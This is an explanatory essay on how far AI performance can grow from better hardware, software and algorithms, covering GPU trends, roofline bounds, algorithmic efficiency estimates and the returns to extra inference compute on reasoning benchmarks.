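Together's paper on the compiler also tested which aids helped the agents. Barber (2026), in *Make this forward pass as fast as possible*, summarises several surprising results:

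- With a library of background knowledge, agents achieved speedups 25–31% lower in the same amount of time.
- Agents that started from strategies written by experts did worse than agents told simply to make the model's forward pass "as fast as possible".
- Tools that engineers had built for research and logging got in the way. Agents spent up to 43% of their tool calls on understanding the systems around them.
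- Agents with full access to the source code spent about 20% of their time reading it, but eventually found better optimisations than agents given a simplified description of the program.

The team got more use out of a fast, reliable measurement system that could swap new code into a running engine. It also used a mathematical model to rank ways to divide an AI model across several GPUs, so that agents tested only the most promising ones. The CompoundingKernel team's search also depended on measurement speed.

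The results seem to conflict with D2K-Bench, where explanations of experts' designs made GPT-6 Astra's kernels 24% faster. But that advice was about the same kernels the agents had to write, and the benchmark limited turns instead of time, so time spent reading hurt them less. The usefulness of an aid may also change quickly as models improve. Barber, who works on GPU programming tools at Meta, says the aids that failed looked like standard advice from about six months earlier.

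### The argument between Dettmers and Fu

In December 2025, two researchers who had worked on making AI more efficient drew opposite conclusions about how much room for improvement remained. Tim Dettmers, of Carnegie Mellon University and the Allen Institute for AI, developed widely used methods for storing models in fewer bits. Dan Fu, of the University of California, San Diego, leads the kernels team at Together AI.

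Tim Dettmers's essay *Why AGI Will Not Happen* is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of what people can. In a passage reprinted in *Quoting Tim Dettmers* (2025), he criticises people who treat better hardware as abstract and forget that "computation is physical". As arithmetic takes less time and energy, moving data to the arithmetic units takes up a larger share of both. He argues that GPUs reached their best performance for the money around 2018, and that later gains came from features that engineers can add only once, such as tensor cores and smaller number formats. He expected only one or two more years of scaling.

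In his reply, *Yes, AGI Can Happen*, Fu argues that training often uses only about 20% of a chip's peak arithmetic capacity, and inference often less than 10%, according to Together AI's *Research POV* (2025). He concludes that better software and chips, designed together, could raise performance by another factor of ten. He adds that current models are a poor measure of what current hardware can do, because companies trained them on older chips before the newest clusters were ready.

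Fu and Dettmers discussed their essays a month later on The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling?* (2026), where both recommended using AI agents. Their hardware claims are easier to reconcile than the essays' titles suggest, because Fu's figures concern how well software uses existing chips, while Dettmers mostly addresses how much better the chips can get.

### How much faster could training become?

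If training uses 20% of a chip's peak arithmetic, better software can make the same computation at most five times as fast (1/0.2). H100s usually sustain only 80–85% of their claimed peak, which lowers the limit to a little over four times.

Many training runs have less room to speed up than that. *The case for more fine grained tracking of compute for AI* gives a typical utilisation of 35–50% for well-optimised workloads and 10–20% for others. A run at 50% utilisation could become at most twice as fast.

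The figures also depend on which peak speed the calculation uses. An H100 that performs 400 trillion useful FLOP/s is using 40% of its 16-bit peak but only 20% of its 8-bit peak. Part of the gap between Fu's 20% and the higher figures could therefore come from the choice of peak rather than a difference in speed. A laboratory gains from the higher 8-bit peak only if it can calculate in 8 bits without making the model worse.

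Fu's factor of ten also seems to need a change of number format. Raising utilisation from 20% to 100% would make a run five times as fast, and switching from 8-bit to 4-bit numbers could double that on chips that calculate twice as fast in 4 bits. With a more realistic utilisation of 50%, the run would be five times as fast after switching formats.

Better kernels may provide only a small part of this. Suppose that matrix multiplications run at 78% of peak, as DeepGEMM's do, and account for all the useful arithmetic. If overall utilisation is 20%, these multiplications take up only 0.20/0.78, or 26%, of the time. Running them at peak speed would make training 6% faster. Eliminating the rest of the time would make training 3.9 times as fast, but much of that time goes to communication between GPUs, memory-bound operations and waiting for the slowest chip. Engineers can shorten these or overlap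 them with arithmetic, but can't remove them completely.

### Why inference needs a different measure

Low arithmetic utilisation is much weaker evidence of waste in decode, because decode is often limited by memory bandwidth. At full bandwidth, one H100 serving the 70-billion-parameter model to seven users, each with 4,000 tokens of context, uses only 2% of its peak arithmetic throughput, and no kernel could make that computation faster.

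A provider can raise arithmetic utilisation without faster code by serving more users in each batch. Eight H100s that share the model reach about 14% this way when they serve 322 users.

Bandwidth utilisation is a better measure of how much faster a decode setup could run. By that measure, vLLM had room for a 2.5-fold speedup in Cohere's test. In an extreme case, SemiAnalysis tested eight B200s with a single user, and conventional software reached only about 9% of the bandwidth limit, which leaves room for a speedup of nearly twelve times.

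Fu is therefore right that software leaves a lot of performance unused, at least where a single user wants very fast output. The SemiAnalysis case also shows why faster memory alone may not help much. The B200s need 3.9 milliseconds for each token, and reading the data takes 0.33 milliseconds of that. If the other delays stayed the same, doubling memory bandwidth would save 0.17 milliseconds and make decoding less than 5% faster.

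Better software would make the same hardware upgrade more valuable. If engineers cut the other delays from about 3.6 milliseconds to 0.3, decoding would become about six times as fast. Doubling the bandwidth would then speed it up by another 36%.

### Are chips still getting better?

For *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) collected data on 102 GPUs released between 2007 and 2025. They fitted exponential curves to the peak speed, memory, price and power of each year's best chips. You can check the two rows on speed and bandwidth per dollar against the rows above them, since the growth in each ratio follows from the growth in speed or bandwidth and the growth in price.

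| Best NVIDIA chip of each year | Growth per year | Doubling time (years) |
|---|---:|---:|
| 16-bit arithmetic speed | 68.7% | 1.3 |
| Memory bandwidth | 29.6% | 2.7 |
| Release price | 22.7% | 3.4 |
| Power | 8.6% | 8.5 |
| 16-bit speed per dollar | about 37% | about 2.2 |
| Bandwidth per dollar | 5.6% | about 13 |
| 16-bit speed per watt | 55.4% | 1.6 |
| Bandwidth per watt | 19.4% | 3.9 |

These trends support Dettmers's point about data movement. Arithmetic speed grew much faster than bandwidth, and bandwidth per dollar grew only 5.6% a year, a rate at which it takes 18 years to rise 2.7-fold. Buyers have therefore seen much slower progress on memory-bound decode than on work limited by arithmetic.

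The fitted curves don't support the idea that performance per dollar has generally peaked, but they can't rule out a peak after 2018, because Del Sozzo and colleagues fitted each curve to the whole period. 16-bit hardware and tensor cores, introduced in 2016 and 2017, raised 16-bit speed roughly tenfold. A one-time jump of that size can make the average growth rate look high even if progress later slows.

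More recent chips give Dettmers some support. NVIDIA's B300, released in 2025, performs 4,500 trillion 8-bit FLOP/s, against 1,979 trillion for the H100 from 2022. But the B300 has two large pieces of silicon, called dies, while the H100 has one, and each B300 die is only 14% faster than an H100. NVIDIA had little choice but to add a second die, because its dies were already close to the largest size that chip factories can print.

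The B300 also draws 1,100 watts, compared with the H100's 700. Dividing power by speed gives about 0.35 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per 8-bit operation for the H100 and 0.24 for the B300, a fall of 31% in three years. Calculating in 4 bits reduces the B300's figure to about 0.08 picojoules, so the smaller format helped far more than the other improvements. Engineers can't halve the number of bits many more times, and Del Sozzo and colleagues consider it implausible that such gains will continue.

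NVIDIA's Rubin is harder to reconcile with the claim that chips have stopped improving. In the four years since the H100, 16-bit speed has risen 42% a year, slower than its long-term trend, while memory bandwidth has risen 55% a year, nearly twice as fast as its trend. Relative to these trends, the chip has improved most in the area that Dettmers considers the main obstacle. Rubin may still offer less value for money than these figures suggest if its price has risen too.

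Price is also imperfect evidence of a physical limit. NVIDIA sells more than 90% of data-centre GPUs, according to Del Sozzo and colleagues, and can charge more when demand is high. If a competitor forced it to lower its prices, performance per dollar would improve without any change in the chips.

A chip can also become more useful without doing arithmetic any faster. Baseten's *3.2 GPU Architecture Generations* lists the same peak speed for the H100 and the later H200, but the H200 has 141 GB of memory, up from 80 GB, and a bandwidth of 4.8 TB/s, up from 3.35 TB/s. With the 70-billion-parameter model and 4,000 tokens of context per user, a single H200 has room for 54 users, while an H100 has room for seven. At full bandwidth, the H200 generates about 1,840 tokens per second across all users, and the H100 about 300. The difference is so large mainly because the model barely fits on one H100.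 It would be much smaller if groups of eight chips were compared.

The physical limit on transistors may be several years away. Epoch AI's older forecast, *Predicting GPU Performance*, predicts that GPUs built from today's kind of transistor will stop improving between 2027 and 2035. It assumes that engineers can't shrink transistors below roughly the size of a silicon atom. Dettmers's estimate of one or two years fits only the beginning of that range. The forecast covers 32-bit arithmetic, so it does not include gains from smaller number formats.

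### Larger clusters and newer models

Companies can keep scaling for a while by buying more chips, even if individual chips improve slowly. The forum post *Slowdown After 2028* estimates the size of the largest training clusters.

| Year | Cluster | Total 16-bit speed (FLOP/s) |
|---:|---|---:|
| 2022 | about 24,000 A100s | 7.2 × 10¹⁸ |
| 2024 | about 100,000 H100s | 1 × 10²⁰ |
| 2026 | 400,000–500,000 Blackwells | about 1.1 × 10²¹ |

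Total speed rose about 14-fold in the first two years, as each chip became 3.3 times as fast and the number of chips rose about fourfold. It was due to rise another 11-fold in the next two years, with chips 2.5 times as fast and four to five times as many of them. More than half of the growth therefore came from buying more chips, which requires more money and electricity.

Fu was right that models available in late 2025 did not show what the next clusters could do. But a bigger cluster does not necessarily lead to a proportionally bigger training run, since companies also need chips for experiments and for serving customers. According to the forum post, training compute will probably grow three to four times more slowly after 2027–2029, so progress comparable to that of the six years after ChatGPT's release could take 20 to 25 years. That slowdown would begin close to the end of Dettmers's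 forecast period, December 2027.

Models improved considerably in the year after the two essays. Fu had pointed to models that could write fast GPU kernels with guidance from people. By late 2026, GPT-6 Astra could write kernels without that guidance, and its kernels on D2K-Bench were about 15% faster than the experts'. This is evidence against a general halt in AI progress, but it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from better hardware.

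Dettmers left efficiency research in August 2024 to work on coding agents. He later explained that model compression, his speciality, was reaching diminishing returns. By September 2026, he was reporting in *dlab Open Source Week* (Dettmers, 2026) that agents could do a year's worth of engineering and experiments in weeks, or sometimes days. He also expected university labs to do the most exciting research of the next decade because their limited resources force them to find better methods.

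## Can a better algorithm get round the hardware limit?

A speed-of-light bound applies to one specific computation. Users usually just need a good answer, and a different computation may give the same answer with less work. For example, adding the whole numbers from 1 to 1,000,000 takes 999,999 additions, and no kernel can do them faster than the chip's arithmetic allows. The formula *n*(*n* + 1)/2 gives the same total in three operations.

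A roofline bound applies to a particular computation, and a better algorithm can do the same task with a different one. This is the best reason not to treat the roofline as a ceiling on AI progress. Some agents on D2K-Bench beat the bound for the original program by changing the computation. But the new computation has its own roofline bound, which eventually limits further speedups.

### Moving less data for the same answer

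FlashAttention, which Tri Dao and colleagues introduced in 2022, speeds up the attention step without changing its result, except for rounding differences. In this step, the model compares a "query" from each token with the keys of the other tokens to score each pair. It turns each token's scores into weights that add up to one, then uses them to take a weighted average of the tokens' values. A text of *n* tokens has *n*² scores. A simple implementation writes them all to main memory, reads them back to compute the weights, writes the weights, and reads those back to compute the averages.

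For 8,192 tokens, with queries, keys and values that are each 128 numbers long, the table of attention scores takes up 134 MB in 16-bit numbers. The table of weights is the same size, and moving one or the other four times in total transfers 537 MB. The queries, keys, values and results add only 8 MB. An H100 takes at least 163 microseconds to move all this data, but only 35 microseconds to do the 34 billion FLOPs.

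FlashAttention never writes the full table. It loads the keys and values in blocks and keeps three running quantities for each query: the highest score so far, *m*; the sum of *e*^(*s* − *m*) over all scores *s* so far; and the sum of the values, each multiplied by its *e*^(*s* − *m*). If a new block contains a higher score *m*′, the kernel multiplies both sums by *e*^(*m* − *m*′). Dividing the second sum by the first at the end gives the exact average. At best, only the 8 MB move to or from main memory, which takes 2.5 microseconds. The bound falls from 163 microseconds to 35.

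That 4.7-fold gain can't be repeated, because the computation is now compute-bound. The algorithm also does little for decode, because each user has only one new query, so the table of scores is a single row, and the chip still has to read the whole KV cache.

To go further, engineers have to change what the model computes. Doubling the length of a text quadruples the number of scores, so researchers have proposed many kinds of attention whose computation grows more slowly. *Debunking claims about subquadratic attention* concludes that the known ones either still grow quadratically as implemented in practice or do worse on tests of capability. In *Linear Transformers Are Faster After All*, putting a layer that needs less computation directly into GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, made it learn significantly worse.

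### Fewer bits per number

Smaller number formats can shorten both memory time and arithmetic time. The table shows how quickly a Rubin GPU could generate tokens for one user with a 70-billion-parameter model if reading the weights were the only limit.

| Bits per weight | Possible values, at most | Size of weights (GB) | Tokens per second, at most |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 16 | 65,536 | 140 | 137 |
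| 8 | 256 | 70 | 274 |
| 4 | 16 | 35 | 549 |
| 2 | 4 | 17.5 | 1,097 |
| 1 | 2 | 8.8 | 2,194 |

Going from 16 bits per number to one takes only four halvings, and current chips already support the first two. Each bit removed also roughly doubles the gap between neighbouring values, so rounding errors grow quickly. To limit them, NVIDIA's 4-bit format adds an 8-bit scaling factor for every 16 numbers, which raises the real size to 4.5 bits per number. With the same overhead, a 2-bit format would take up 2.5 bits per number, saving 44% of the memory instead of half. It would save no arithmetic time on a chip that can't calculate in fewer than 4 bits.

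### Running only part of a model

In a mixture-of-experts model, many layers contain a set of smaller networks called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for any one token. Processing a token therefore takes about 74 billion FLOPs, 18 times fewer than the 1.3 trillion it would take if the model used all its parameters.

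The saving in bytes is just as large for a single user, but it shrinks with batching, because different tokens need different experts. DeepSeek-V3's router picks 8 of the 256 experts in a layer for each token. If it picks them evenly, a batch of 10 tokens uses about 27% of the experts, and a batch of 100 uses 96%. With 100 tokens, the chips read nearly the whole model on every pass, but each expert processes only about three tokens.

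Using the arithmetic units fully therefore takes far more users. With 8-bit weights on H100s, each expert must process about 295 tokens per pass, which requires a batch of about 9,400 tokens. The provider also needs enough memory for all 671 billion parameters. This helps explain why Erdil's efficient setting for DeepSeek-V3 used 54 GPUs, while the one for Llama 3.1 405B used only 8.

### Training a small model to match a large one

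Distillation trains a small "student" model to imitate a large "teacher". The student usually learns to reproduce the probability the teacher assigns to every possible next token, which provides more information than the single token that came next. Replacing a 70-billion-parameter model with an 8-billion-parameter student cuts both the FLOPs per token and the bytes of weights by a factor of nearly nine.

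If the student is good enough for the job, this gets round the old bound completely. But the teacher has to exist first, and using it takes a lot of compute. Training a model takes about six FLOPs per parameter for each token, and running one takes about two. For a trillion tokens of text, training the student therefore takes 4.8 × 10²² FLOPs, and running the teacher over the same text takes 1.4 × 10²³. Counting only the student's training understates the compute used by a factor of about four, even before adding the compute used to train the teacher.

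A student also has fewer parameters than its teacher for storing information. It may match the teacher on the tasks its developers chose for training but fall behind on others.

### The Fourier transform as a test case

The Fourier transform breaks a signal, such as a recorded sound, into the frequencies it contains. Since 1965, programmers have computed it with the fast Fourier transform (FFT), which takes a number of operations proportional to *N* log *N* for *N* data points. In October 2026, OpenAI published an AI-generated algorithm that needs fewer operations. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, says this number grows as *N* times log *N* to the power 0.9999999999999, where the number of 9s is approximate.

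For a million points, that formula would save about three operations in every ten trillion. The FFT uses only about 105 million operations, so the saving is far less than one. In *Faster Fourier Transform*, Cook (2026) therefore calls the new method faster "in some VERY theoretical sense".

OpenAI improved on this in November with a method that needs about *N* times the square root of log *N* operations, and proved that no method can do fundamentally better. Maier (2026), in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims*, explains that both results concern linear circuits, in which each operation forms a weighted sum of two earlier values. For a million points, log₂ *N* is about 20 and its square root about 4.5, so the new method could reduce the number of operations by a factor of four to five at most, if its constant factor were as small as the FFT's.

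Even that would not make the transform faster on an H100, because memory bandwidth limits its speed. By the usual count, an FFT takes 5*N* log₂ *N* FLOPs, or 105 million here. Each point is a complex number stored as two 32-bit numbers, so the chip has to read and write at least 16 bytes per point, or 16.8 MB in total. The intensity is therefore at most about 6 FLOPs per byte. An H100 can perform 67 trillion ordinary 32-bit FLOP/s, which puts its ridge point at 20 FLOPs per byte.

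| Method, for 2²⁰ points | FLOPs (millions) | Arithmetic (µs) | Memory traffic (µs) | Shortest time (µs) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| FFT | 105 | 1.6 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Square-root method, same constant | 23 | 0.4 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| No arithmetic at all | 0 | 0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |

If an earlier kernel had left the data in the chip's cache, main memory would no longer be the limit, and fewer operations could help. But OpenAI's paper gives no explicit constant factor for the faster method, and a constant more than 4.5 times the FFT's would cancel the saving at this size. The linear-circuit model also leaves out data movement, which, as Maier notes, dominates the running time of real FFT programs. In *What AI math is like*, vitalik.eth (2026) describes most of AI's recent algorithmic discoveries as "galactic", meaning that their constants are too large for them to matter at any practical size.

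Theorists judge such results differently. OpenAI also found a way to multiply integers in slightly fewer than *n* log *n* steps. The first version of the method lowered the exponent of the logarithm by only 2⁻¹⁸². Harvey, who helped find the previous best method, still calls this "a gobsmackingly enormous improvement" in *On the recently proposed o(n log n) integer multiplication algorithm* (2026). Earlier advances were far smaller.

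Engineers have sped up Fourier transforms on GPUs by adapting them to the hardware. *FlashFFTConv* (Fu, Kumbong and colleagues, 2023) computes convolutions with the FFT up to 7.93 times as fast as PyTorch, and runs complete models up to 4.4 times as fast. It fuses the steps and turns the transform into matrix multiplications, which can run on tensor cores. It can finish sooner than an ordinary FFT even when it performs more operations.

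### Fewer multiplications for matrices

A faster way to multiply matrices would matter much more to AI, because multiplying matrices is most of what language models do. The ordinary method takes *n*³ multiplications for two *n* × *n* matrices. In 1969, Volker Strassen found a method that needs about *n*^2.81, and by 2024 other researchers had lowered the exponent to about 2.371. OpenAI's results of October and November 2026 include an algorithm that reaches 9/4, or 2.25, and a proof that no algorithm can reach a lower exponent. Many computer scientists had been confident that the lowest possible exponent was 2, according to Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*.

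*Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) states the proof's minimum for *n* × *n* matrices of any size as *n*^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions, not counting additions. For *n* = 8,192, that is about 320 million, while the ordinary method uses 550 billion. In principle, a better algorithm might need up to 1,700 times fewer multiplications.

That could not produce a 1,700-fold speedup on an H100. With 16-bit numbers, ordinary multiplication takes at least 1,112 microseconds, and moving the three matrices to or from memory takes 120 microseconds. Memory bandwidth therefore limits any such algorithm to about a ninefold speedup.

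Practical gains are much smaller, because these methods replace multiplications with additions, which are memory-bound. Strassen's method splits each matrix into four blocks and multiplies blocks seven times instead of eight. For *n* = 8,192, this saves 139 microseconds of arithmetic, but it also requires 18 additions of blocks. Run as separate kernels, these take at least 30 microseconds each, or 541 microseconds in total. An engineer would have to fuse most of the additions into the multiplications to match the speed of the standard method.

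### How fast do algorithms improve?

Better algorithms still contribute significantly to AI. Most of their gains come from designing and training models differently, so that a given capability takes less compute.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated this algorithmic efficiency from 1,324 benchmark scores for 179 models. Few models take all the same tests, so they fitted a single capability score *C* for each model and a difficulty for each benchmark. They then assumed that

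*C* = *k* log *F* + *b*,

where *F* is the FLOPs used in training, *k* is the benefit of extra compute and *b* is the quality of the algorithms and data. If *b* rises by Δ*b* in a year, a developer can reach the same capability with *e*^(Δ*b*/*k*) times less compute.

To find *k*, they compared models of different sizes within three generations of Meta's Llama, because each generation used a single training recipe. The average *k* was 0.168. Among the most capable models at each time, *b* rose by 0.297 a year, which gives *e*^(0.297/0.168), or about a sixfold gain per year. They left out distilled models because the teacher's compute would distort the result.

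The estimate depends heavily on *k*, which comes from only 12 models. The first Llama generation gives a gain of about fivefold a year, the second about fourfold, and the third twentyfold. Allowing for statistical error as well, Ho and colleagues put the range at 1 to 50. Following the models with the best algorithms for their time, instead of the most capable ones, raises the central estimate to about ninefold.

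Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, similarly writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the recent growth in capabilities has come from algorithmic progress, though compute remains "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10²⁶ FLOPs in training, as Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) also reports.

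Kaplan also published a curve showing how Anthropic's pretraining loss has fallen over time. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and the loss measures its errors. The curve therefore leaves out improvements in reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches models to solve problems and write code.

Outsiders can't calculate a yearly rate from an upper limit on compute, and the limit may not cover the strongest models. In a discussion on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a page of the forum LessWrong, Vladimir Nesov points out that Anthropic gave the limit for "most" of its models, so Mythos and Fable may have used more compute.

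### Gains that grow with scale

The formula that Ho and colleagues used assumes that a better algorithm cuts the compute needed by the same factor at every scale. If the algorithm also raises *k*, from *k*₁ to *k*₂, that factor is proportional to *F*^(*k*₂/*k*₁ − 1), where *F* is training compute. If *k* rises by 10%, the factor doubles each time training compute grows a thousandfold. Part of what looks like progress in algorithms is then due to larger training runs.

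Gundlach and colleagues (2025), in *On the origin of algorithmic progress in AI*, found that much of the efficiency gain from better algorithms depends on scale. An earlier estimate had put the total gain between 2012 and 2023 at 22,000-fold. Using small experiments and published results, they could explain less than a hundredfold gain, or at most about 1.5-fold a year. Most of the rest came from the switch from an older design, the LSTM, to the transformer, whose advantage grows with scale. With that switch included, they could explain a 6,930-fold gain, but only for large training runs.

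Another small-scale test also found slow progress. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Dwarkesh Patel and Jerry Han (2026) trained models with the public methods and public data of each year from 2019 to 2025, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOPs. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, training became 44 times as efficient in six years, or about 1.9 times as efficient each year.

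That is far below sixfold, but the experiment tested only pretraining, and laboratories may be keeping better methods and data secret. It also used less than a hundred-thousandth of the compute of a large modern run, so most of any gain that appears only at scale would not show up. The result also suggests that much of what is called algorithmic progress is progress in collecting and filtering data.

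The less often a laboratory measures its algorithmic progress, the more growth in compute inflates the estimate. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives the example of a hypothetical company that trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOPs one year and another with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOPs and new algorithms the next. Matching the second model with the old algorithms would take 10²⁶ FLOPs, so the gain is 3.3-fold. If the company instead tries the new algorithms at the first year's scale, matching the result with the old ones takes 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOPs, a 2.5-fold gain. Davidson expects the difference to be small in practice because companies probably compare their algorithms every few months, before compute has grown much. Companies could check this by publishing gains measured at the earlier scale, which are the most relevant to whether software gains can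 build on one another with a fixed stock of chips.

### Is there a minimum for a task?

The proofs about Fourier transforms and matrices set minimums for exact mathematical operations. A language model doesn't have to perform either operation to write a good program, so the proofs don't show how much compute good programming takes.

The argument for a theoretical limit on speeding up attention no longer works. *Fast RoPE Attention* (2025) describes a sharp threshold in the size of the numbers entering the attention step. A fast method can approximate the result below that threshold, but above it no method could be much faster than comparing every pair of tokens, provided that a conjecture called the strong exponential time hypothesis was true. vitalik.eth lists a disproof of the ordinary exponential time hypothesis among AI's recent results. The strong version implies the ordinary one, so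 it must be false too.

For some tasks, simple counting gives the minimum memory needed. A model that has to recite a billion random bytes from memory needs at least a gigabyte of parameters, because random data can't be compressed. Developers can often avoid even this limit by letting the model look facts up.

Nobody has found a comparable minimum for reasoning or programming. If a model reaches some level of skill after 10²⁶ FLOPs of training, we know only that the skill requires no more than that. If algorithms became six times more efficient each year, the same skill would take about 1.7 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs after ten years, which a single H100 could perform in half an hour at peak speed. No known theorem rules this out, but the sixfold estimate has a range of 1 to 50, which makes it a poor basis for a ten-year forecast.

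## What does more inference on a single problem buy?

A model can use extra inference on a problem to reason for longer or make more attempts. Either usually raises accuracy, but each further gain tends to take more compute than the last. How much more depends mainly on how hard the problem is for the model and whether there is a way to identify a correct answer.

### Reading a logarithmic cost axis

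OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) introduced o1, a model trained to write a long chain of thought before it answers. One chart plots o1's accuracy on AIME, a hard mathematics exam for American high-school students, against the compute used for each answer. Accuracy rises almost in a straight line, but the compute axis is logarithmic and has no numbers.

Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford University, explains in Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025) why such a line is less impressive than it looks. If accuracy *A* follows a straight line against the logarithm of compute *C*, then

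*A* = *a* + *b* log₁₀ *C*,

and every further gain of *b* points takes ten times as much compute. Ord calls exponentially rising costs "the characteristic signature of brute force", but adds that some refined methods have them too. The o1 chart alone can't show which kind of method o1 is.

Accuracy can't exceed 100%, so the line must eventually flatten. Ord notes that the full curve is usually S-shaped and looks straight between about 20% and 80% accuracy.

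Actual cost figures are available for OpenAI's next reasoning model, o3. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports a test of a preview version on 100 private puzzles from ARC-AGI, a benchmark that is easy for people but was very hard for earlier language models.

| Setting | Attempts per puzzle | Tokens per puzzle | Cost per puzzle | Score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
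| Low compute | 6 | 335,000 | $26 | 75.7% |
| High compute | 1,024 | 57 million | $4,560 | 87.5% |

Using 172 times the compute added 11.8 points, or about 1.6 points per doubling. At that rate, another 11.8 points would cost about $784,000 per puzzle. Attempts averaged about 56,000 tokens in both settings, so the extra compute went to more attempts rather than longer ones.

The dollar figures have changed several times. In January 2025, Ord put the high-compute cost at about $3,000 for a puzzle that an untrained person would solve for $3. ARC Prize then raised its price estimate tenfold, and in April Ord (2025) put the cost at about $30,000. The current figure dates from December 2025 and uses the price of a later model, o3-pro. These revisions affect comparisons with o1, but not the factor of 172, which is a ratio of compute. After the tenfold increase, Ord noted that o3 was barely above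 the o1 trend, but the low-compute cost has since fallen from about $200 to $26, close to the original $20.

Ord's essay also describes three ways the curve could improve. A method that halves the cost of every score shifts the whole curve to the left, which is useful but modest when costs rise exponentially. A steeper curve is worth more. If *b* doubles, a gain that used to take 100 times the compute takes only 10 times. Raising the level at which the curve flattens is also valuable, because it allows scores that no amount of spending could reach before.

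### How far longer reasoning helps

*Compute-Accuracy Pareto Frontiers for Open-Source Reasoning Large Language Models* (Prucs, Csutora and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 open models on five mathematics and science benchmarks. Each model answered every question once and could reason until it filled its context window. The researchers estimated the FLOPs used for each answer and compared this with accuracy. Accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of compute, then levelled off. On the two easiest benchmarks, it levelled off below 10¹⁶ FLOPs per question, which is about ten seconds of an H100's peak 16-bit arithmetic, while on harder ones it levelled off only with much more compute.

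Most points on these charts represent different models, so the curves partly show that some models are better than others. One model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, appears at three levels of reasoning effort.

| Benchmark | Low effort | Medium | High |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 92.2% | 93.4% | 92.9% |
| MATH-500 (competition problems) | 89.6% | 95.6% | 95.4% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 55.0% | 68.6% | 70.7% |
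| AIME 2025 | 43.3% | 56.6% | 80.0% |

Extra effort made almost no difference to school arithmetic but nearly doubled the AIME score. The exact shape of the AIME curve is uncertain because the exam has only 30 questions, and the three scores correspond to 13, 17 and 24 correct answers. The second increase is larger here, but the first is larger in the officially reported results (37.1%, 72.1% and 91.7%).

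Prucs and colleagues also found that nearly all the models used more compute on questions they got wrong than on questions they got right, so a disproportionate share of the money goes on wrong answers. The finding doesn't show that long reasoning causes mistakes, since hard questions lead to both.

Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026) tested whether the extra reasoning itself can do harm by controlling its length in *When More Thinking Hurts*. They cut the model off at a set number of tokens, and if it was about to stop sooner, they added the word "Wait" to keep it going. The table shows the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-32B, an open reasoning model, on 60 AIME questions.

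| Reasoning tokens | Accuracy |
|---:|---:|
| 500 | 28.2% |
| 2,000 | 37.8% |
| 4,000 | 46.5% |
| 8,000 | 53.8% |
| 12,000 | 55.8% |
| 16,000 | 54.9% |

Going from 2,000 to 4,000 tokens added 8.7 points, the next doubling added 7.3, and the one after that added only 1.1, so returns at the highest token counts were even worse than logarithmic. The 0.9-point fall after 12,000 tokens is weak evidence that more tokens hurt performance, since it amounts to about half a question. The fall on GPQA Diamond was larger, from 55.6% at 10,000 tokens to 53.1% at 16,000, or about five of its 198 questions.

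Zhou and colleagues read 80 cases in which the model had the right answer and later changed it to a wrong one. In 54 of them, it explicitly reconsidered the right answer and rejected it. On one counting problem, it reached the correct answer, 220, then decided it had counted some cases twice and changed the answer to 198. In another 16 cases, it went wrong while exploring a different approach. It is less clear how often this happens. They report that, beyond about 7,000 tokens, the model lost more right answers on AIME than it gained, but this is inconsistent with their accuracy figures, which kept rising until 12,000 tokens.

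The best length also depended on the problem. On MATH-500, accuracy peaked at about 1,000 tokens for the easiest problems and 7,500 for the hardest. A provider that gives every question 7,500 tokens therefore wastes most of them on the easiest ones.

### Larger budgets and stronger models

A flat curve may reflect the test rather than the model. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, mostly from the UK's AI Security Institute, tested up to 12 leading models on seven benchmarks. On the five main ones, they allowed 5 to 30 million tokens per run, ten to a thousand times the usual limits. When a model's context filled up, a summary replaced the earlier work. The model could also submit many answers to the same problem, and in half of these runs it was told after each submission whether the answer was right.

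On several benchmarks, including FrontierMath's research-level mathematics problems, scores kept rising as inference budgets grew well past the usual limits. Newer models generally scored higher at large budgets, partly because they solved harder tasks, so testing only at small budgets may underestimate the newest models most. But the FrontierMath result is based on only 12 problems, and a model that is told when its answer is right has help that most users can't provide.

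These results are consistent with those of Zhou and colleagues, who tested two much smaller models at no more than 16,000 tokens. Together they suggest that the point where more reasoning stops helping can shift a lot as models and tools improve. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) grouped benchmark results by the half-year in which each model came out. Later models usually reached their best score at a larger token budget, but in every period the gains still shrank as the budget grew.

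### Why long problems are hard

A longer chain of reasoning has more places to go wrong. If each of *n* steps succeeds with probability 1 − *e*, and one uncorrected error ruins the answer, the chain succeeds with probability (1 − *e*)ⁿ. With a 1% error rate per step, a model gets through 10 steps 90% of the time, 100 steps 37% of the time and 500 steps less than 1% of the time.

*Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models* (Laber, Shafi and colleagues, 2026) found this kind of decline in practice. It tested five models from one family, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, on simple tasks of adjustable size, such as adding up a list of *n* numbers. The probability of success fell roughly as *e*^(−*n*/*ν*), where *e* is now the mathematical constant and *ν* measures how long a list the model can handle. For addition, *ν* was about 26 for the smallest model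 and 364 for the largest.

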